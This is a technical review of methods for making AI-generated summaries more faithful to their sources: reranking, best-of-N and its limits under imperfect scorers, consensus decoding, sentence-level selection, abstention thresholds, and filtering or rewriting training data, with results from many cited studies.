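The student kept most of the reranking teacher's gain. On XSum, the DAE error rate was 65.4 for greedy decoding, 56.3 for the teacher and 58.8 for the student, which took 0.47 seconds per summary. The lookahead teacher had a lower error rate of 52.5, but its student had 58.0, so more than half of the lookahead teacher's advantage over the reranking teacher was lost.

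The procedure can be repeated, with each student's reranked summaries used to train the next. After two rounds, the student's DAE error rate was lower than the original teacher's (54.0), and after five rounds it was 45.9. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference, fell from 36.6 to 33.6 between the first and fifth rounds. Some of that fall is welcome, since many XSum references contain unsupported details. The reranking teacher apparently chose its summaries by BS-Fact alone, so DAE is a partly independent check, but a student that copied more would also do better on DAE. The human raters saw no summaries from the students.

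### Newer models and medical reports

Modern language models make fewer mistakes than BART even without reranking. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) tested reranking with Llama-3.1-8B in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*. The model summarised what one political side says about a topic across several articles, writing nine summaries for each input. A second language model graded the summaries for coverage (how many of the main points they include) and faithfulness, and the one with the best grades was selected.

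Annotators then compared the key points in the summaries with those in the articles. Reranking raised coverage from 0.347 to 0.410 and faithfulness, the share of a summary's points that the articles support, from 0.642 to 0.673. It also reduced copying, lowering average density from 1.82 to 1.45. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own summary, or having several copies of it debate, improved coverage and faithfulness less than reranking did. More rounds of revision or more copies in the debate improved coverage but not faithfulness.

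The judge may be one reason the gain in faithfulness is small. In an earlier test by Ri and colleagues, a smaller language model with the same kind of prompt had the highest correlation with the true faithfulness of the summaries, 0.71, but it correctly ordered only 54% of pairs about the same article, compared with 77% for AlignScore. A judge that gives whole grades from 1 to 5 will often give two candidates the same grade, which lowers the correlation only slightly but leaves a reranker with no basis for choosing between them.

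In radiology, overlap with the source document turned out to be a poor basis for choosing a summary. A radiology report has a long section of findings and a short section called the impression, which states what matters for treatment. In *FactReranker*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2023) generated ten candidate impressions for each report and measured how well the medical terms and relations in them matched those in the radiologist's own impression. Beam search's top candidate scored 44.3. Choosing the candidate with the most overlap with the findings lowered the score to 38.2, because the findings contain many details that a radiologist would leave out. FactReranker instead predicts which facts the radiologist would include and picks the candidate closest to that prediction. It scored 53.2, more than half of the way from 44.3 to the 60.1 that a perfect choice among the ten would have scored.

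This measure tracks agreement with one radiologist rather than faithfulness. In one example, "Unremarkable chest examination" scored zero against "No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process", although both report no alarming findings. Still, the experiment shows that a candidate can be close to the source and yet be the wrong summary.

### How much an imperfect scorer can help

The gains are often modest because scorers are imperfect. Suppose 30% of a model's samples are faithful. The chance that eight independent samples are all unfaithful is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so a perfect scorer would find a faithful one about 94% of the time.

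Now suppose the scorer says only yes or no, and accepts 90% of faithful samples and 20% of unfaithful ones. Out of 100 samples it accepts 27 of the 30 faithful ones and 14 of the 70 unfaithful ones. An accepted sample is therefore faithful with a probability of 27/41, or 66%. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the scorer accepts something, but does not change this percentage. In general, if a share *p* of the samples is faithful and the scorer accepts a share *a* of the faithful and *b* of the unfaithful ones,

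P(faithful | accepted) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The share of accepted samples that are faithful depends mostly on how often the scorer accepts unfaithful ones. Accepting every faithful sample would raise that share only from 66% to 68%, whereas accepting 5% of unfaithful samples instead of 20% would raise it to 89%. A better summariser also helps. If 95% of its samples are faithful, only 1.2% of those the original scorer accepts are unfaithful. That figure is probably too optimistic, since a strong model's few errors tend to be subtle, and the scorer accepts subtle errors more often.

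The calculation also assumes that all documents are equally difficult. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies a case where difficulty varies. Models wrote programs until one passed a set of tests, and a larger set of hidden tests was used to check whether the accepted program was wrong. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts. On the harder tasks that remained, a program that passed was more likely to be wrong, so the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts.

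The same thing would happen with summaries. Suppose 55% of the samples are faithful for the easy half of the documents and 5% for the hard half, still 30% overall. With the scorer from above, an accepted summary is faithful 85% of the time for an easy document and 19% of the time for a hard one. If the summariser gets one attempt per document, most accepted summaries belong to easy documents, and 66% of all accepted summaries are faithful, as before. If it keeps trying until the scorer accepts a summary, every document gets one and the figure drops to 52%. A summary accepted on the fifth attempt is faithful only 31% of the time, because a document that has had four rejections is almost certainly hard.

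In the coding experiments, the best number of attempts was therefore small even when computation was free. When the harm of a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number was five or fewer for all four models that Stroebl and colleagues examined. They expect the ceiling to apply in any field where the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, though the best number will depend on the material.

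A graded score matters here because the reranker picks the summary with the highest score, rather than any summary above a fixed threshold. As N grows, the selected summary's score tends to rise. This helps if the highest scores belong mainly to faithful summaries. But some unfaithful summaries also score very high, and Soetedjo and colleagues show a case where ranking only by consistency with the source selects an inconsistent summary.

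### How far best-of-N moves the output

Researchers usually measure how strongly a method optimises a score by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its outputs and those of the original model. The divergence is the average, over texts that the method returns, of the logarithm of each text's probability under the method divided by its probability under the original model. It is zero if the method leaves these probabilities unchanged.

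For best-of-N there is a short derivation. Line up everything the model might write from the lowest score to the highest, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of N samples lands at position *u* with density *N* × *u*^(*N*−1), since any of the N samples can be the best and the others must all lie below it. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density. The average of log *u* is −1/*N*, so the result is

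KL = log *N* − (*N* − 1) / *N*

This gives a divergence of 1.2 for 8 samples, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000, using natural logarithms. Going from 8 samples to 1,000 takes 125 times as much compute and increases the divergence about fivefold.

The formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. They give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large N is, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same text twice among the N samples and no two texts have the same score. With the yes/no scorer above, which accepts 41% of samples, the divergence stays below log(1/0.41), or 0.89, for any N. The formula doesn't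 cover beam search, because beam candidates are not independent samples.

Beirami and colleagues also proved that the best of N samples scores higher than a fresh sample at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 89% for N = 8. This comparison uses the same score that was used to select the sample, so a higher score need not mean a more faithful summary.

A simpler bound is more useful in practice. Best-of-N can make any particular text at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample, whereas reinforcement learning has no such limit. Suppose that once in 10,000 samples a summariser writes a particular content-free sentence that many scorers wrongly rate highly. Even if the scorer always ranks that sentence first, best-of-eight will return it at most eight times in 10,000.

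### When more candidates make the result worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and used these as proxies to select among answers to a wide range of instructions. The true reward at first rose along with the proxy reward, then levelled off and fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

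With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the true gain from best-of-N followed the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α describes how fast quality improves at the start and β how fast over-optimisation eats into the gain. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The gain is largest at *d* = α/2β and back at zero at twice that distance, which means four times the divergence. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, the way back can be long. If quality peaks at 8 samples, it takes about 330 to lose the whole gain. If it peaks at 100, it takes about 5 million.

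Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*), but needed much more divergence for the same effect, so one can't compare the two methods by their divergence. In these experiments, a KL penalty affected the true reward in the same way as stopping training earlier.

Random scoring errors can't explain the fall. If the errors are independent of quality and both follow a normal distribution, a fixed share of any rise in the score reflects a real rise in quality. When errors and quality vary equally, that share is half. Such errors make selection less efficient, but they don't lower true quality. A fall means that some candidates score highly for reasons unrelated to quality, and that stronger selection finds more of them.

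Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows at most with the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Past a certain point, drawing more candidates can't help because the scorer was trained on too few comparisons to tell which is better.

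Their experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people, up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, and between 600 and 300,000 training comparisons. The best true gain closely followed the predicted square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Over that range, the square root rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, so 500 times as much data gives a fairly small improvement.

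None of these curves comes from a faithfulness scorer. Aouad and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, trained their proxies on outputs from the same model whose answers they later ranked. An entailment scorer has usually not been trained on the summariser's output, so quality may well peak at a smaller N, which has to be measured. One way is to generate 16 candidates for each of 100 documents and take the first candidate, the scorer's choice among the first four, and its choice among all 16. People then rate these summaries, at most 300 in total, without knowing how each was chosen. With 100 documents, only differences of about ten points will show up reliably. If 16 candidates are no better than four, four are enough. According to Khalaf and colleagues, quality changes direction at most once, so if the ratings rise and then fall, drawing more candidates probably won't raise them again.

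## Adding consensus, sentence selection and withholding

When generating more candidates no longer helps, further gains have to come from making better use of the existing ones. Best-of-N gives each whole summary one score and picks the highest, so a single summary that was scored too high can win. A reranker can rely less on that score by also checking whether the candidates agree with one another, or by selecting individual sentences instead of whole summaries. The system can then withhold any output that still scores below a threshold.

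### Choosing the candidate that agrees with the rest

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding picks the output that is most similar, on average, to everything else the model wrote for the same input. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the usual procedure. The model generates N samples, a utility function *U* measures how similar each pair is, and the method returns the sample *y* with the highest value of

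(1 / N) × Σ *U*(*y*, *y*′)

where the sum runs over all the samples *y*′. The source document plays no part in this choice.

The method comes from machine translation. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) argued for it because even the most probable translation has so little probability that picking it is essentially arbitrary. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) points out that majority voting is a special case of the method. In majority voting, a language model answers a question several times and the most frequent answer is chosen, so the utility is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't.

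Agreement among sampled summaries can indicate faithfulness because errors tend to differ between samples. Suppose an article reports 14 injuries, and 40% of the samples give that number while the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong numbers. Each wrong number appears in 10% of the samples, so the right number is four times as common as any other, even though most samples are wrong.

This only works if the utility function is sensitive to the difference. Two summaries that differ in one number share nearly all their words, so a measure of word overlap scores them as almost identical. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (2026) combines word overlap with similarity in meaning, which may have the same weakness. An entailment model is a more natural choice because it can detect that two numbers contradict each other.

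### ConSUM: agreement plus a source score

Soetedjo and colleagues use entailment in this way in their method, ConSUM, which has four steps:

1. The summariser generates 16 candidates and, separately, 64 pseudo-references, which stand in for a human-written summary. The pseudo-references come from random sampling that excludes very improbable tokens.
2. One of two scorers, FENICE or FIZZ, compares each candidate with the source. Both split the summary into individual facts and check these by entailment.
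3. MENLI, an entailment-based measure, compares each candidate with every pseudo-reference. That takes 1,024 comparisons per article, and a candidate's average is its agreement score.
4. Both scores become z-scores, which give the distance from the mean in standard deviations, and the candidate with the highest weighted sum wins:

final score = 0.75 × z(agreement) + 0.25 × z(source consistency)

With these weights, ConSUM selects mainly by agreement, because a lead of one standard deviation in agreement makes up for a deficit of three in source consistency.

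The evidence for that weight is weak. Soetedjo and colleagues tried five weights and averaged several quality and faithfulness measures for each. With FENICE on CNN/DailyMail, a weight of 0.75 on agreement tied with a weight of zero. On XSum, mixing the two scores did much better than using either alone, but 0.25 was slightly better than 0.75. The evidence for using separate pseudo-references is stronger. They almost always worked better than comparing the candidates with one another, and faithfulness scores rose as more of them were used.

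The main results come from three older summarisers and from Llama-3. The table gives averages for the older three, using candidates generated by random sampling. Higher is better on all four measures, so a contradiction score closer to zero is an improvement.

| Candidates selected by | FIZZ, CNN/DailyMail | MENLI entailment, CNN/DailyMail | FIZZ, XSum | MENLI contradiction, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
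| No reranking | 39.36 | 4.46 | 16.91 | −31.15 |
| FENICE only | 55.83 | 5.96 | 28.84 | −24.20 |
| FENICE and agreement | 52.44 | 10.44 | 27.79 | −20.36 |
| Agreement only | 47.26 | 11.29 | 26.21 | −18.07 |

Soetedjo and colleagues highlight that selecting summaries by FENICE and agreement together raised the FIZZ score on CNN/DailyMail from 39.36 to 52.44. But selecting by FENICE alone raised it to 55.83. Adding agreement to FENICE lowered the FIZZ score in all six combinations of dataset and sampling method. In four of the six, selecting by agreement alone gave a lower score than not reranking at all.

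Adding agreement gives a clear extra gain only on MENLI, and the agreement term maximises a version of MENLI. In translation, *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) likewise found that selected outputs do best on the metrics used to select them. The MENLI results also compare the selected summary with the human-written reference, not the source. On XSum, where most references contain unsupported details, closeness to the reference is weak evidence of faithfulness.

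FIZZ isn't a neutral judge either, because it works much like FENICE and so probably favours summaries that FENICE selected. ConSUM does better in the reverse comparison, where FIZZ selected the summaries and FENICE scored them. Adding agreement then raised the score in five of the six settings, though by two points at most (from 64.70 to 66.68 on XSum). Across both comparisons, most of the improvement seems to come from the source score, and agreement adds little that a separate scorer can detect.

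The human evaluation can't show whether adding agreement to FENICE or FIZZ helps, because it left out the summaries selected by either score alone. Three crowdworkers per article rated summaries of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles on a scale from 1 to 5. For factuality, FENICE with agreement averaged 4.87, the summary without reranking 4.79, FIZZ with agreement 4.77 and agreement alone 4.74. Two of the three new methods scored slightly below the summaries without reranking, but differences this small on 50 articles could easily be due to chance. The reported correlation of 0.70 between raters is also inflated, because it uses only the two raters who agreed best on each article.

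### Errors that most samples share

Consensus fails when many samples make the same error. If the 60% of samples that got the number of injuries wrong all gave the same figure, perhaps the number of people evacuated, MBR decoding would choose a summary with that figure.

An example published by Soetedjo and colleagues shows that selection can keep an error that candidate summaries share. A baby spent 22 hours under rubble after the 2015 earthquake in Nepal. His father called the army, which searched until midnight, gave up and came back the next morning. The summary selected by agreement alone states that the father searched for 22 hours before calling the army. FIZZ alone chose a summary with the same mistake, and adding agreement did not change its choice. The summary produced without reranking states that the army searched for 22 hours. Only FENICE selected a summary that correctly gave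 22 hours as the time the baby spent under the rubble.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often a model gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked. They asked models trivia and science questions and drew 15 random samples for each question a model got wrong. If all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer, they counted the error as self-consistent. Larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer other errors. As models improve, a growing share of their errors are therefore ones that voting among samples can't detect.

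They also tested a detector that treats disagreement among samples as a sign of error. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but only between 0.36 and 0.54, about chance or worse, for self-consistent ones. The low AUC for self-consistent errors largely follows from their definition, since the samples never disagree on them.

Different models seldom shared such errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer. This suggests taking the pseudo-references from an unrelated model. The benefit may be smaller for summaries, though, because a confusing sentence in the source can mislead every model that reads it, whereas errors in trivia come from what each model has memorised.

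### Building a summary from separate sentences

Another weakness of reranking whole summaries is that the best candidate may still contain a bad sentence while a rejected one contains a better version of it. In *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, Wang, Wang and Xu (2026) generate 12 candidate summaries, split them into sentences and assemble a new summary from those sentences.

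Each sentence *i* gets a coverage score *g*, based on its word overlap with the source, and a faithfulness score *m* from MiniCheck. Its utility is a weighted sum of the two:

*u*ᵢ = λ₁*g*ᵢ + λ₂*m*ᵢ

A third score, *R*ᵢⱼ, measures how similar sentences *i* and *j* are in meaning. The general objective is to choose the set of at most *B* sentences that maximises

Σ *u*ᵢ − α Σ *R*ᵢⱼ

where the first sum covers the chosen sentences, the second covers every pair of them, and α sets the penalty for repetition. Without the penalty, the selector might pick three versions of the same well-supported fact.

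The version used for the main results replaces this sum with a determinant. For two sentences of quality *q*₁ and *q*₂ and similarity *k*, its basic form is

*q*₁² × *q*₂² × (1 − *k*²)

Two sentences of quality 0.9 with a similarity of 0.9 give a determinant of 0.12. Replacing one of them with a sentence of quality 0.7 and a similarity of only 0.3 to the other raises the determinant to 0.36, so the selector chooses the weaker but less similar sentence. The selector adds one sentence at a time, always the one that gives the largest determinant. It then puts the chosen sentences in the order of the source passages they most resemble, without rewriting them.

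The tests used CNN/DailyMail and Multi-News. Each Multi-News summary covers several articles about the same event, and PRIMERA is a summariser built for such groups of documents. The table compares a single summary generated in the usual way with the assembled one.

| Summariser and dataset | MiniCheck | AlignScore | FaithLens | ROUGE-Lsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 95.0 → 97.7 | 91.6 → 94.6 | 98.0 → 99.6 | 41.1 → 36.3 |
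| Llama, CNN/DailyMail | 76.0 → 87.6 | 75.1 → 79.6 | 99.1 → 98.9 | 35.3 → 22.9 |
| PRIMERA, Multi-News | 63.1 → 85.4 | 53.3 → 71.3 | 64.5 → 79.7 | 37.3 → 32.8 |
| Llama, Multi-News | 60.5 → 83.2 | 59.0 → 72.6 | 68.5 → 95.1 | 34.8 → 28.2 |

MiniCheck helped to select the sentences, so AlignScore and FaithLens provide better evidence. For Llama on CNN/DailyMail, the gain shrinks from 11.6 points on MiniCheck to 4.5 on AlignScore and disappears on FaithLens. On Multi-News, all three scorers show a large improvement. This is plausible because summarising several articles together leaves more room for error and the pool contains more alternatives.

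Shorter output doesn't explain the gains. In a separate test with a fixed number of sentences, the assembled BART summaries were longer than the usual ones (63 words against 53 for three sentences) and still scored higher. Copying is harder to rule out, because sentences that reuse the source's words get higher coverage scores and Wang and colleagues report no measure of copying. Overlap with the reference (ROUGE-Lsum) fell by about a third for Llama on CNN/DailyMail, so those summaries may also miss some of the main points.

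Student annotators nevertheless preferred the assembled summaries. In 100 blind comparisons on CNN/DailyMail, they chose the assembled summary 61 times and the usual one 26 times, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They rated the assembled summaries higher for consistency with the source (4.47 against 4.03 out of 5) but slightly lower for coherence (4.36 against 4.42). Only one person judged each pair.

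These comparisons don't show that choosing sentences is better than choosing whole summaries. The usual summary was a single output, while the selector chose sentences from 12. A fair test would also rerank the same 12 summaries with MiniCheck and keep the highest-scoring one whole. Wang and colleagues did include rerankers, but those were trained mainly to match reference summaries.

Recombining sentences can also create errors that no sentence score detects. "He was released on Monday" may be correct in the summary it came from, but wrong after a sentence about a different man. MiniCheck checks each sentence against the document separately, so the finished summary also needs to be checked as a whole.

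The method also has no minimum standard. It rescales the scores within each pool, so the best available sentence gets the top score even if the source doesn't support it. The determinant version then fills its quota whenever the pool has enough sentences. If every sentence about some event is wrong, the summary may still include one.

### Withholding output below a threshold

A threshold on the original, unscaled score sets that minimum. The system either removes output that scores below it or sends that output to a person. Removing a sentence leaves a gap that the reader may not notice, while sending it to a person takes up that person's time.

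Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, tested this on summaries of doctor–patient conversations and radiology reports. Their score needs no separate scorer because it uses the attention weights that a language model computes as it writes, which determine how much each new token draws on each part of the input. For every token, they take the largest share of attention given to any one source sentence, then average these shares over the summary sentence. A low average means that attention was spread thinly, which they treat as a sign that the summary sentence has no clear basis in the source.

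HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model fine-tuned on medical data, wrote 3,000 sentences, of which 1,150 were unfaithful. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the sentences, counting those with only partial support as unfaithful, and the team checked 100 of the labels by hand. With nothing withheld, 61.7% of the sentences were faithful. This rose to 72.6% when only the best-scoring 80% of sentences were kept, 76.8% when 60% were kept, and 80.4% when 40% were kept.

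Converting these percentages into numbers of sentences shows what each further cut achieves.

| Share shown | Sentences shown | Unfaithful sentences shown | Error rate | Unfaithful among the last 600 withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 1,150 | 38.3% | – |
| 80% | 2,400 | 658 | 27.4% | 492 (82%) |
| 60% | 1,800 | 418 | 23.2% | 240 (40%) |
| 40% | 1,200 | 235 | 19.6% | 183 (30%) |

The first cut removes 43% of all the errors but only 108 faithful sentences. The second removes 240 errors and 360 faithful sentences, hardly better than withholding 600 of the original sentences at random, which would remove 230 errors. Above the lowest-scoring fifth, this score doesn't separate faithful sentences from errors well enough to justify much further withholding.

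If a clinician reviews the first 600 sentences and corrects every error in them, the full text has 658 errors in 3,000 sentences, an error rate of 22%. This keeps all the sentences and leaves a lower error rate than hiding those 600, which leaves 27.4%.

The best threshold depends on how much harm an error does. Checking a group of sentences is worthwhile if the share of errors in it, multiplied by the harm of one missed error, exceeds the effort of checking one sentence. For the second group of 600, a missed error has to be at least 2.5 times as bad as having to check a sentence. For the 1,200 sentences with the highest scores, it has to be about five times as bad. An error in a patient's record will usually be far worse than that, so a clinician should read all of these summaries and use the score mainly to decide which sentences to check most carefully. For a news digest, hiding the lowest-scoring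 fifth might be enough.

The score worked much less well for Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model. Its AUC was 0.59, compared with 0.77 for the medical model, and withholding a moderate share of the output raised the proportion of faithful sentences only from 62% to 64 or 65%. When less than a fifth of the output remained, that proportion fell below 62%. For this model, a simple measure of similarity between each summary sentence and its closest source sentence did better, with an AUC of 0.70. A threshold that works for one summariser may therefore be nearly useless for another.

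An error rate per sentence also understates the chance that a summary contains an error. If 72.6% of sentences are faithful and errors occur independently, only 38% of three-sentence summaries are error-free. Anyone who promises readers error-free summaries has to base the threshold on the share of whole summaries without errors.

Setting a threshold takes labelled examples from the complete system. If the system shows the best of 16 candidates, people should label selected summaries, because selection inflates scores and a threshold set on single samples would be too lenient. They can then sort the summaries by score and lower the threshold until the error rate above it reaches the acceptable limit. A low limit needs many labels, because even if 60 summaries above the threshold contain no errors, the true rate could still be close to 5%. People should then check the threshold on a second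 labelled set, since the first will make it look slightly better than it is.

Documents whose summaries fail should go to a person or remain without a summary. Sending them back to the summariser until a summary passes would bring back the problem with repeated attempts, which is that the summaries that finally pass are the least reliable.

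## Filtering and labelling the training data

Developers can also apply a faithfulness threshold to the training summaries before training. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in these summaries, whether or not the document supports it, so the simplest remedy is to drop document-summary pairs that score below the threshold.

### Dropping unsupported pairs in 45 languages

The largest test of this is mFACE, from *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation* (Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues, 2022). It used XLSum, a collection of about a million BBC articles in 45 languages, with summaries taken from the articles much as in XSum. An entailment model scored every article-summary pair, and those above 0.5 passed. The share that passed ranged from 28.29% for Punjabi to 68.96% for Japanese, with an average of 41%. Some of this spread may come from the scorer,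 whose entailment training data covered only 15 languages.

The team then fine-tuned the same large summariser in several ways. They trained one version on all the data, one on only the pairs that passed, and one on a random subset of the same size. They trained another on all the data, with a control token (a special symbol) in front of each article to mark whether its summary had passed. When this model writes a new summary, the input always includes the token for "entailed". The idea comes from Filippova's *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020), which used several degrees of hallucination instead of two labels.

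Training produces a series of saved versions of a model, called checkpoints. For most models, Aharoni and colleagues evaluated both the checkpoint with the best ROUGE score and the one with the best entailment rate. For 100 articles in each language, three annotators judged each summary on whether the article supported all of it.

| Training data | Checkpoint chosen by | Entailed, by the scorer | Supported, by people | Length relative to reference |
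|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | ROUGE | 64.3% | 44% | 0.93 |
| All | Entailment | 67.8% | 47% | 0.88 |
| Random subset | ROUGE | 69.6% | – | – |
| Filtered | ROUGE | 72.2% | 46% | 0.89 |
| Filtered | Entailment | 76.5% | 52% | 0.87 |
| All, with control token | ROUGE | 72.2% | 49% | 1.00 |
| All, with control token | Entailment | 71.4% | 47% | 0.81 |

Filtering raised the entailment rate by eight or nine points, but human ratings rose by only two points with checkpoints chosen by ROUGE and five with checkpoints chosen by entailment. The entailment rate overstated the improvement because the same scorer had selected the training data. Without filtering, choosing the checkpoint by entailment instead of ROUGE raised human ratings by three points. That checkpoint came after 3,600 training steps and the one with the best ROUGE after 15,000, which suggests that training longer on unfaithful references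 teaches the model to add more unsupported content.

Training on a random subset produced two thirds of the eight-point gain that came from training on the scorer's subset. Each model was trained only once, so chance may have affected these results, but a claim that filtering works needs a comparison with a random subset.

Control tokens received higher human ratings than filtering when the checkpoint was chosen by ROUGE score, and the summaries were as long as the references. Roit and colleagues later compared both methods against reinforcement learning, using a single scorer.

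### Combining several scorers

A filter that uses only one scorer lets through whatever that scorer misses. In *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022) therefore used three: DAE, BARTScore and a version of BERTScore that compares the meaning of words in the summary and the article. They dropped every article-summary pair that any scorer ranked in its lowest quarter, and released the rest as SummFC. This kept between 53% and 58% of the pairs in CNN/DailyMail, XSum and the English part of XLSum. The scorers partly agreed on which pairs to drop, since 42% would have remained if their scores were independent and 75% if they had always agreed.

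On XSum, a BART model trained on SummFC had an average DAE score of 0.447, compared with 0.420 for the full data and 0.413 for a random subset of the same size. On BARTScore, however, SummFC and the random subset were almost the same (−2.383 and −2.386), and the full data scored −2.452. ROUGE-2, which measures overlap with the references, fell only slightly, from 21.8 with the full data to 21.5 with SummFC, while the random subset gave 20.3. The faithfulness scores came from the same scorers that filtered the data, and no people rated the summaries, so the evidence of a real gain is fairly weak.

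Dropping the lowest quarter also ignores how clean a dataset is. On CNN/DailyMail, where most references are faithful, this rule discarded about 133,000 pairs, many of which were probably fine.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) filtered more strictly in *Improving Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization via Data Distillation*, using thresholds on DAE, SummaC and a scorer based on filling in blanks. Their BART model scored 78.3 on QAFactEval for CNN/DailyMail, against 71.5 with all the data and 72.7 with SummFC. This is better evidence because they did not use QAFactEval to filter the data. But ROUGE-2 fell from 20.3 to 18.5 on CNN/DailyMail and from 20.3 to 16.9 on XSum. They blame the strict filter, which they believe led the model to write shorter and less abstractive summaries.

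### What a threshold throws away

Scorers are better at detecting support when a summary uses the source's own words. To see how this affects the training data, suppose 400 of 1,000 pairs have faithful summaries, of which 200 stay close to the source's wording and 200 are abstractive.

| | All pairs | Kept at 0.5 | Kept at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, close to the source | 200 | 190 | 170 |
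| Faithful, abstractive | 200 | 120 | 50 |
| Unfaithful | 600 | 120 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 430 | 250 |
| Faithful share of total | 40% | 72% | 88% |
| Abstractive share of faithful | 50% | 39% | 23% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removes 90 unfaithful summaries and 90 faithful ones, and 70 of the faithful ones are abstractive. A model trained on the stricter set will tend to copy more from the source. The same scorer will then probably give its summaries higher scores because of the copying, so the bias will look like an improvement.

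A better option is to have a stronger judge check the 180 summaries that scored between 0.5 and 0.9. If it accepts 90% of the faithful summaries and 10% of the unfaithful ones, the final set has 340 summaries. About 89% of them are faithful, as with the strict threshold, but 38% of the faithful ones are abstractive. Measuring coverage and density before and after filtering will show whether this step is necessary.

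Filtering may leave too little of a small dataset to train on. In XLSum, Scottish Gaelic went from 1,313 examples to 557. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, removed every pair whose summary contained a name, number, date or medical condition that was missing from the source. In a collection of medical reviews, this left only 245 of 3,568 training pairs. Many summaries in that collection give the date up to which the evidence is current, which the source text doesn't include.

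Deleting only the offending sentences kept 3,479 of those pairs. On CNN/DailyMail, this cut the share of outputs with such an unsupported detail from 68.1% to 32.0%, compared with 66.7% when whole pairs were dropped. Shorter outputs could explain some of the difference. XSum summaries are one sentence long, so deleting the sentence removes the whole pair.

### Letting the model's own loss decide

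Loss truncation uses the model's own loss instead of a faithfulness scorer. The loss on a training example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the reference summary. A detail that isn't in the document is hard to predict, so it should raise the loss. Kang and Hashimoto checked this on 300 news headlines in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020). The average loss was 34.3 for headlines that added facts and 20.5 for those the text entailed.

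Kang and Hashimoto's procedure first trains on every example, because early losses are a poor guide to individual examples. It then tracks recent losses and skips examples whose loss is above a chosen percentile. People rated the resulting headlines 3.79 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.51 for an ordinary model using beam search and 3.63 for headlines written by humans. However, Kang and Hashimoto also restricted the output to the most probable tenth of the model's samples, so skipping high-loss examples doesn't account for all of the improvement.

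Loss truncation works poorly when faithful and unfaithful references have similar losses. On XSum, Flores and Cohan found an average loss of 0.043 for faithful references and 0.049 for unfaithful ones after one pass through the data. No cutoff can separate two groups that overlap so much, and truncation only lowered the share of outputs with unsupported details from 76.9% to 72.6%. Faithful summaries with unusual phrasing also have high losses, so truncation can discard good abstractive references.

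### Rewriting the references

In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, Adams and colleagues (2022) trained a model to rewrite sentences in doctors' summaries of hospital stays that lacked full support in the earlier notes. By their criteria, 59% of the summary sentences lacked full support, so filtering them out would have removed a great deal of the data.

The training examples were supported sentences with wrong medical terms swapped in and words deleted, and the model learned to restore the originals from the notes. The model then wrote ten revisions of each unsupported sentence, and one was chosen by score. In one reference, for example, the patient had received two cough medicines that weren't in the notes. The revision kept the cough, dropped the medicines and added the breathing support from the notes.

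The comparison below includes most of the methods in this section, all on the same data. "Coverage" here is the share of the reference's supported medical terms that appear in the generated summary.

| Treatment of the references | Medical terms without support | Sentences entailed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| Control token | 36.5% | 51.5% | 49.0% |
| Loss truncation | 36.3% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
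| Ignoring unsupported terms in training | 33.8% | 55.0% | 47.7% |
| Filtering | 18.4% | 61.6% | 46.9% |
| Replacing with a source sentence | 5.4% | 78.6% | 52.4% |
| Rewriting | 5.6% | 76.3% | 57.1% |

Filtering halved the share of unsupported terms but slightly reduced coverage. Rewriting did much better on both measures. Pasting in the closest source sentence achieved most of the same gain in faithfulness, so the main advantage of rewriting is that the summaries cover more and read less like copied notes.

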